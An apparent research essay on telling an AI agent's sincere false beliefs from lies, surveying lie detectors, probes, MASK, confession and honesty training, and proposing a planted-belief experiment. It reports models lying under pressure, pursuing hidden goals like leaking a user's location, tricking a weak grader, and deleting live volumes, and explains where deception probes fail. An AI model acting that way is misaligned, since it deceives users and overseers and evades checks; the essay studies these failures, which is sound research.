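Beliefs can also change with the context. Researchers often measure a belief in one conversation and assume that the model keeps it in the next. If it doesn't, they may mistake an honest statement for a lie or count an error that isn't there. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief. That would spoil a test of lie detection, but it would provide a sincere error for a test like ours.

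In both cases, training may produce a reflex instead of a belief. A model can learn to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, without believing the answer. Fine-tuning might similarly give an agent the "-2" habit described earlier without giving it the false belief, and a detector that reported no false belief would then be right.

Taking labels from a model's written reasoning is a bigger problem for unstated false beliefs than for lies. If a model writes that it plans to deceive someone, researchers can confidently label the case as deception, though the detector may learn to recognize the wording rather than the deception. But if an agent writes down its false belief, the case is no longer an example of an unstated one. At best, we could take the label from a copy of the agent that states the belief and test the detector on copies that don't, after checking that they hold it too.

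Unlike a liar, a mistaken agent has no reason to hide its belief, and we don't have to show that it wants to mislead anyone. Answers from a copy of the agent are therefore better evidence than answers from a liar, although asking the question can still create the belief in the copy.

Tests designed for lie detectors may not measure how well they detect sincere errors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers to each question and discards the questions that the model gets wrong. This makes sense for detecting when a model contradicts what it knows, but it removes every sincere error from the test. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and Africa (2026) found that many models trained as test cases for lying can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. They built 13 models whose beliefs they could verify in the reasoning text, and still concluded that current lie detectors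 can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) accepts a belief as planted if the model predicts its training documents well and could do so only by taking the claim as true. The second condition is hard to check. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that asserted a false claim and included an instruction to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model didn't believe the claim.

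### Why most alarms can be wrong

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if false beliefs are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and acts on a false belief in 100 of them. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 steps. That gives 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 90 of 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. In general,

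share of alarms that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of steps with a false belief, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of the other steps that it wrongly flags.

The same detector would look much better on a test set in which half the cases contain a planted belief. Among 10,000 such cases, it would raise 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be right. A test should therefore report s and f separately so that users can apply their own estimate of π. If false beliefs affect 1% of steps, f would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be right.

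Showing that f is this low takes many controls. If a detector raises no false alarms on 100 independent controls, the 95% upper limit on f is still about 3%. At that rate, it could raise nearly 300 false alarms in the 9,900 steps.

An alarm is therefore best used to choose which steps get a second test. If the detector names a belief, such as "orders-2 is a test copy", the simplest second test is to look up what orders-2 is attached to. If it is a test copy, there is no false belief to investigate. If it isn't, we still need the correction test described earlier to check whether the agent believed it was. Running the correction test on all 585 alarms would take 175,500 runs (100 unchanged, 100 corrected and 100 placebo runs per alarm), so it makes sense to do the lookups first.

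Suppose the second stage confirms 80% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 72 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 59% of the confirmed alarms are correct. But the two stages together miss 28 of the 100 cases, 10 at the first stage and 18 at the second. The calculation also assumes that the second stage isn't especially likely to confirm the first stage's false alarms. A probe and a natural language autoencoder that read the same activations may well make the same mistakes. The correction test depends on the agent's behavior, so it should fail for different reasons.

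Steps aren't independent either. The 100 cases might come from five false beliefs that each last for 20 steps. Grouping alarms by belief would avoid most of the repeated tests and keep one easily detected belief from dominating the detector's score.

### A sound test for an agent

The planted belief should matter to the agent's task. For example, we could invent a hosting company and plant the claim that a number at the end of one of its volume names always means the volume is a copy. The model's training data would contain nothing about this company that contradicts the claim, just as it contains nothing about events after its cutoff.

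We could then run the same agent in two replica accounts, one where the rule is true and one where it is false because some volumes with trailing numbers serve live customers. The weights and any traces of the planting are identical, so a detector that only recognizes planting would flag both accounts. A good detector would report the same rule in both, and comparing the rule with each account would show that it is false only in the second. We should also plant other claims that are true in both accounts, such as how the company's delete command works, and count a false alarm whenever the detector reports that the agent has one of them wrong.

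Before scoring the detector, we have to check that the planting worked. We can question copies of the agent, argue with them, and use the deletion and backup jobs described earlier to see whether they act on the rule. We should check the belief again just before the deletion, in case something the agent read has changed it. We also need to decide which runs to exclude before we see the detector's results, or we could discard its failures.

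The documents should describe the claim in a neutral tone, and the detector shouldn't have been trained on the same claims or on documents from the same generator. The detector also has to beat simple methods. If asking the agent about surprising beliefs reveals the claim, or a language model can guess it from the log, access to the activations has added little.

The score should depend on whether the detector names the right proposition, so a vague report such as "The agent is confused about volumes" shouldn't count. A judge could read the detector's report and pick the best match from ten candidate beliefs, including close rivals such as "a trailing number marks a live volume". Guessing would be right 10% of the time. "orders-2 is a test copy" should get a separate score, because it follows from the planted rule but covers only one volume.

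Documents work less well for planting beliefs about the current state of an account, because agents usually form those beliefs during a run. We could instead give the agent an outdated listing, much as Pakhomov and colleagues left a false success message in place. But the false information would then be in the log, where a detector could find it without reading the agent's belief.

Even a careful test of this kind may overestimate how many natural errors a detector would catch, since planted beliefs tend to stand out. Testing the detector on failures like Gemini CLI's missing folder would also help, because nobody planted that mistake and the commands make it fairly clear.

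## What honesty training changes and what it leaves

We would need fewer detectors if honesty training could make agents report their beliefs accurately. But a simple argument suggests that this training does nothing about silent false beliefs:

1. Honesty training rewards agreement between what a model says and what it believes.
2. A sincerely mistaken model already says what it believes.
3. So the training puts no pressure on the model to correct its mistake.
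4. If the model never states the mistaken belief, the training never scores it.

Suppose orders-2 is live, and an agent deletes every volume that it takes for a test copy. The table compares three kinds of reward, where 1 is a reward and 0 is none:

| Agent believes | Agent says | Reward for honesty | Reward for true statements | Reward for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | "Copy" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
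| Copy | "Live" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Live | "Live" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Live | "Copy" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy | Nothing | Not scored | Not scored | 0 |

An honest agent earns the same honesty reward whether it is right or wrong about the volume, so this reward gives it no reason to change its mind. Only the reward for results depends on beliefs that the agent never states.

The second premise is true by definition if the belief is firm. But an agent that thinks orders-2 is 70% likely to be a copy, and writes without qualification that it is one, isn't quite saying what it believes. Honesty training could teach it to write "probably a copy", which might prompt someone to check.

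The first premise is easier to dispute, because trainers can't observe a belief directly. They have to use a substitute, such as the model's answer to a neutral question, another model's judgment, or the truth. If they use the truth, they are rewarding accuracy, and the model can lose reward for a sincere error.

### How MASK separates lying from being wrong

Many tests of honesty mostly measure how much a model knows. In March 2025, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, introduced a test that measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. The test has three steps:

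1. The researchers give the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organization that the truth would embarrass.
2. They ask about the same claim three times without this pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
3. They compare the answers. A statement that differs from the belief is a lie, and a belief that differs from the truth is an inaccuracy.

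A model with a false belief therefore counts as honest if it repeats that belief under pressure and as lying if it says the opposite, even though the opposite is true.

The share of examples in which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that honesty and accuracy can vary separately, but it doesn't show what honesty training does to a particular model's beliefs.

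All these models are now old, and there are few reported scores for newer ones, according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a replication. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used some MASK scenarios along with other ways of eliciting lies. Larger models generally lied less in their tests, but GPT-OSS-120B lied more often than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (42% of cases versus 26%). The mix of scenarios was different, so we can't compare these rates with the original ones.

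MASK also cannot find a belief that the model never states, because it needs both a statement and an answer to a direct question.

### Teaching a model to admit its mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. Each began with a school-level question, which the model answered correctly in half of them and incorrectly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

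The researchers tested the model as an agent. They gave it a goal in its instructions, such as sharing a user's location with an outside email address, and told it to keep the goal secret. When questioned, the original model never admitted to the goal. The trained model nearly always did, and it rarely confessed to a goal it didn't have. The F1 score, which combines these two kinds of accuracy, rose from 0 to 0.98. The trained model also revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

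The training changed what the model said about something it could read in its own instructions, but did not significantly change how often it carried out the hidden goal. Li and colleagues also warn that a model could acquire a goal in training without being able to describe it, and their method relies on that ability.

One of their experiments comes close to testing the argument about sincere errors. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They then compared two kinds of training on these questions:

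- In the first, the model's admissions matched the truth. It learned to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true.
- In the second, its admissions matched its belief. It learned to call its usual answer true and the correct answer false.

In the later tests, training on the model's beliefs largely succeeded in making it admit its hidden goals, while training on the truth mostly failed. So the training that better promoted honesty rewarded the model for standing by its errors. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the researchers measured admissions of hidden goals and don't report whether either kind of training changed the model's beliefs about the hard questions.

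The original training includes deliberate wrong answers, and as a side effect the model starts giving wrong answers elsewhere. On questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly, the model from the original study was wrong 43% of the time, compared with 9% without the training. Chaurasia, Tan and Li later tried to fix this. When they trained on the model's own mistakes instead of invented ones, the error rate was 11%, but the model became much less likely to reveal hidden goals.

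An obvious explanation is that the model believed its own mistakes, so the training taught it to deny things it believed. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this with two sets of mistakes, which the model had made in an average of 13% and 65% of its attempts. The results were almost the same for both, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that belief matters. But both versions did poorly and were compared on only one evaluation, so the results don't rule out a role for belief.

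The model trained on its own mistakes also rejected more of its own wrong answers to new questions (47%, compared with 27% for the model trained on invented mistakes). This kind of training might therefore help a model catch sincere errors. But the test included only wrong answers, so we don't know how many correct answers the models would also have rejected.

Honesty training can also lead a model to state facts it already knows. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. Training the models on honest answers about unrelated subjects was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers, though no method eliminated the false ones.

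This could look to a user as if the training had corrected a false belief, but an agent that has mistaken orders-2 for a copy may have no better belief to reveal. The training is more likely to help if the agent also represents the volume as live, for instance because it read "in use" in a listing and ignored it.

### What confessions miss

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a related method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model answers, it is asked to write a separate report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes anything the model was unsure about. Another language model grades the report's accuracy. This grade doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a failure.

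The researchers trained GPT-5-Thinking this way. It already confessed fairly well, and the training helped somewhat. When they examined the remaining wrong confessions, they found that the errors came from confusion or ambiguity, and they found no case in which the model had left something out on purpose.

We would expect this if a model can't confess to errors it doesn't know about. However, the researchers found no intentional omissions before the training either, so there may have been no lies to remove. We therefore can't conclude that the training removed the lies and left the sincere errors.

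Another of their experiments suggests that confessions might find some sincere errors. A model had to write lines with a set number of words, and it learned to trick a weak grader into accepting the wrong number. The grader caught fewer of these failures as training went on, but the model eventually confessed to nearly all of them. It may have known about the trick from the start, or it may have recounted the words while writing the confession and found mistakes it hadn't noticed before. A grader that checks confessions against the facts rewards this kind of rechecking, so confession training is partly training for accuracy.

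Suppose the agent in the volume example confesses to nothing and reports that it left customer data alone. A grader with only the log would see a successful deletion and might reward the false report. To penalize the error, the grader would need the account's records, such as which machines had been using orders-2.

Confessions can also be false. Cooney and Africa asked Llama 3.3 70B about hidden goals and other misbehavior that nobody had trained into it, and the model confessed on 17% to 27% of the questions. A higher confession rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model is reporting its errors accurately.

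### Do lie detectors fire on sincere errors?

A perfect lie detector would miss a false belief that the AI never states. Real detectors respond to many things besides lies, so some of them might flag a sincere error by accident.

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 situations in which models tend to lie, and trained Gemma 3 models to detect their own lies. They measured how often a detector rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful answer. Training raised this rate from 60% to 95% for the kinds of lies used in training. For other kinds, the rate was only 70% to 75%, barely better than asking an untrained model. The researchers think the detectors learned surface features, such as agreeing with the user or denying an ability.

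Under the labelling instructions, honest mistakes aren't lies, but the paper doesn't report a separate false-alarm rate for them. Some mistakes may also have been mislabelled, because the instructions required the judging model to count a statement as a lie if it conflicted with the evidence, without inferring intent. About a quarter of the original labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

Detectors that read activations have been trained on several different signals, which suggest different behavior on sincere errors:

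- *Whether the model thinks it is honest.* The probe in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) learns from answers such as "Yes, I am being honest" and their deceptive counterparts. It measures whether the model believes it is being honest, so an agent that is sincerely wrong should pass.
- *Whether someone told the model to deceive.* *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained to separate honest instructions from deceptive ones. If a model lies 5% of the time under the first and 60% under the second, "told to deceive" matches "lied" in only (95% + 60%) / 2 = 77.5% of cases. The probes separated the two instructions even when the responses stated nothing that could be true or false. A mistaken agent usually has no instruction to deceive, so these probes would probably ignore it, whatever it believed.
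- *Whether the statement is correct.* In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a general deception probe flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer about Boeing. A probe trained on overt lies did better, possibly because it paid more attention to whether the stated facts were correct. It could flag a sincere error only if the activations contained some sign of the truth.

Detectors that read the text are more likely to fire on a sincere error. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, which reviews a lie-detection contest, notes that a judging model could use its own knowledge to guess what the suspect knew. A judge that knew orders-2 was live might therefore accuse a mistaken agent of lying about it. The accusation would still be useful for flagging the error, but it would mislabel the error as a lie. The contest's probes had a different problem. Each of the five gave significantly reversed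 results on at least one new dataset.

None of these studies gives a false-alarm rate for sincere errors. The trivia test by Cooney and Africa can't provide one because, like *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, it leaves out questions that the model gets wrong. We can expect a good lie detector to miss sincere errors, but this is mostly an inference from what the detectors are supposed to measure.

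### The case against the argument

The fourth premise fails if training makes the agent state its assumptions. For example, the agent might have to complete the sentence "This is safe because" before deleting orders-2. If it writes "orders-2 is a test copy", it has stated the belief, and someone can check that belief against the account.

Stating a false belief doesn't correct it, though. Training that rewards honesty would still reward the statement, because the agent believes it. The agent also can't state an assumption unless it recognizes that it is making one. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, hardly ever mentioned permission while it was attacking a real company.

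Training an agent to check its work may help more. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a grid puzzle, adding examples of checking to the training data led models to check their answers properly and report failures. They rarely did either without those examples. Like the training with explicit belief updates described earlier, this goes beyond honesty training by teaching the model to compare its belief with something else.

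A stronger objection is that training on text can change beliefs. Wu, Li and colleagues trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus (*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, October 2026). Each set of about 343 reactions expressed one belief about the speaker, such as that they were incapable or that they were capable, but almost never stated it.

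The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire about other things, such as how they would cope with a problem or explain an event. The models chose the answer that fit the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Training on neutral reactions didn't produce the same pattern.

The training also changed the models' behavior. Models trained to see themselves as incapable could answer about as many factual questions as models trained to see themselves as capable. But when "I don't know" was an option, the first group chose it about three to six times as often on questions that both groups could answer. In effect, the training had given them a false belief about their abilities, which they acted on without stating.

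This and the planted beliefs described in the previous section show that training on text can change beliefs and that those beliefs can affect actions. It's less clear that ordinary honesty training would correct a particular mistake. Wu and colleagues trained each model on many expressions of the same belief, but conversations in which a model admits mistakes about school subjects contain no information about whether orders-2 is live.

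Honesty training might have a more general effect if the model learned that it is often wrong. An agent with that belief might check more volumes before deleting them, but it might also give up too easily. In one study, models trained to see themselves as incapable were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after hearing that an answer was wrong. Both possibilities are speculative, since the study didn't involve honesty training or beliefs about an agent's environment.

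### Do changed words carry over to actions?

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The researchers collected this model's descriptions of itself and trained the original GPT-4.1 on them. The resulting model was slightly more misaligned overall than the one that wrote the descriptions. The increase was in its actions, while misaligned statements remained less common.

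In other results, models' words and actions didn't match. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that a misaligned model's description of itself can differ from its behavior, depending on the subject of its fine-tuning. And the GPT-4.1 agents that learned to admit their hidden goals kept pursuing them. So when training changes what an agent says, we can't assume either that its actions have changed or that they haven't.

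The evidence about internal representations is also mixed. In the censored Qwen models, probes trained on unrelated true and false statements could detect false answers about as well as the models could when asked. So training these models to say false things had left a detectable difference between their internal representations of true and false answers.

Cooney and Africa found that lies trained into a model were much harder to detect than lies it was prompted to tell. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. For detectors that used activations or the model's answer probabilities, balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing. One of their probes worked when a prompt told the model to conceal the user's gender, but failed when they trained the same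 behavior into the model. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the signal this probe relied on.

A probe's reading could therefore change after honesty training even if the underlying belief didn't. Li et al. and Chaurasia et al. couldn't check whether this happened because they trained GPT-4.1, whose activations aren't available to outside researchers.

### Training that rewards results

If an agent loses reward whenever it deletes a live volume, the false belief has a cost even if the agent never mentions it. This is the clearest difference from honesty training. But several kinds of errors can still survive:

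- The scoring may miss the damage. If it counts only the disk space freed, deleting the live orders looks like a success.
- The error may be too rare. If a false belief matters in one task out of 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it never matters in 500 independent training tasks (0.999⁵⁰⁰).
- The belief may be true during training. If every volume with a trailing number is a copy in the training accounts, the agent has no reason to doubt the rule. Anthropic's suggestion that training in simulations taught Claude to assume that real systems were simulated is a possible example.
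- The agent may learn to avoid the damage without correcting the belief. It might learn to save a snapshot before every deletion, and then delete a live volume on a system that doesn't offer snapshots.

A version of Claude showed less biased reasoning when Anthropic trained it on more tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason. That result is about how the model handled evidence, and we don't know whether the training corrected any particular belief.

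Rewarding only results also leaves how often an agent admits its failures largely to chance. Feng and colleagues trained a small Qwen model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, starting from a version that already reported many of its failures. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Across the 20 runs, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When they restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the later random choices, the share of failures admitted ranged from 11% to 88%.

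The researchers say their results can't show whether a model that stays silent about a failure missed it or noticed it and didn't report it. They also found that inserting a paragraph break, which the model had learned to write before a report, made admissions more frequent and consistent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong didn't make them more consistent. An unreported failure is therefore weak evidence of a silent false belief.

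The instability may be smaller in larger models. It also appeared at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but the models' ability to solve the puzzles varied more at those sizes too. Either way, an agent trained only on results could learn not to delete live volumes and still report its mistakes unreliably.

### The experiment that would settle it

No study discussed here trains an agent for honesty and then measures whether a false belief that it never stated has changed. Researchers could test this with the planted rule from the previous section, that a trailing number always marks a copy. They would first confirm that the agent acts on the rule without mentioning it, and then train identical copies in five ways:

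1. Honest admissions that match the model's beliefs, on unrelated subjects.
2. Admissions that match the truth, on the same subjects.
3. Stating assumptions before acting, in unrelated tasks.
4. Tasks scored by their results, including some accounts where the rule is false.
5. The same amount of neutral text.

The neutral text matters because any fine-tuning can have side effects. In the study of first-person reactions, fine-tuning on neutral replies alone made three models choose "worthy" answers 14 to 24 percentage points more often.

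Before and after training, the researchers would ask the agent about the rule, decode its belief with a probe, and give it the deletion and backup jobs in accounts where the rule is false. They would need to retest the probe after each kind of training.

If the argument is right, the first group will state the rule when asked at least as readily as the group trained on neutral text, and will delete live volumes just as often. If the first group deletes fewer live volumes and also starts including them in backups, honesty training has probably changed the belief. If it deletes fewer but still leaves them out of the backups, it may only have become more cautious.

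If the argument is right, these two groups should delete the volume equally often, so a small experiment could appear to confirm the argument by missing a real difference. If both groups delete the volume in about 45% of runs, measuring the difference to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 760 runs per group. The researchers should also repeat each kind of training several times, because two models trained in the same way can differ widely in how often they admit a failure.
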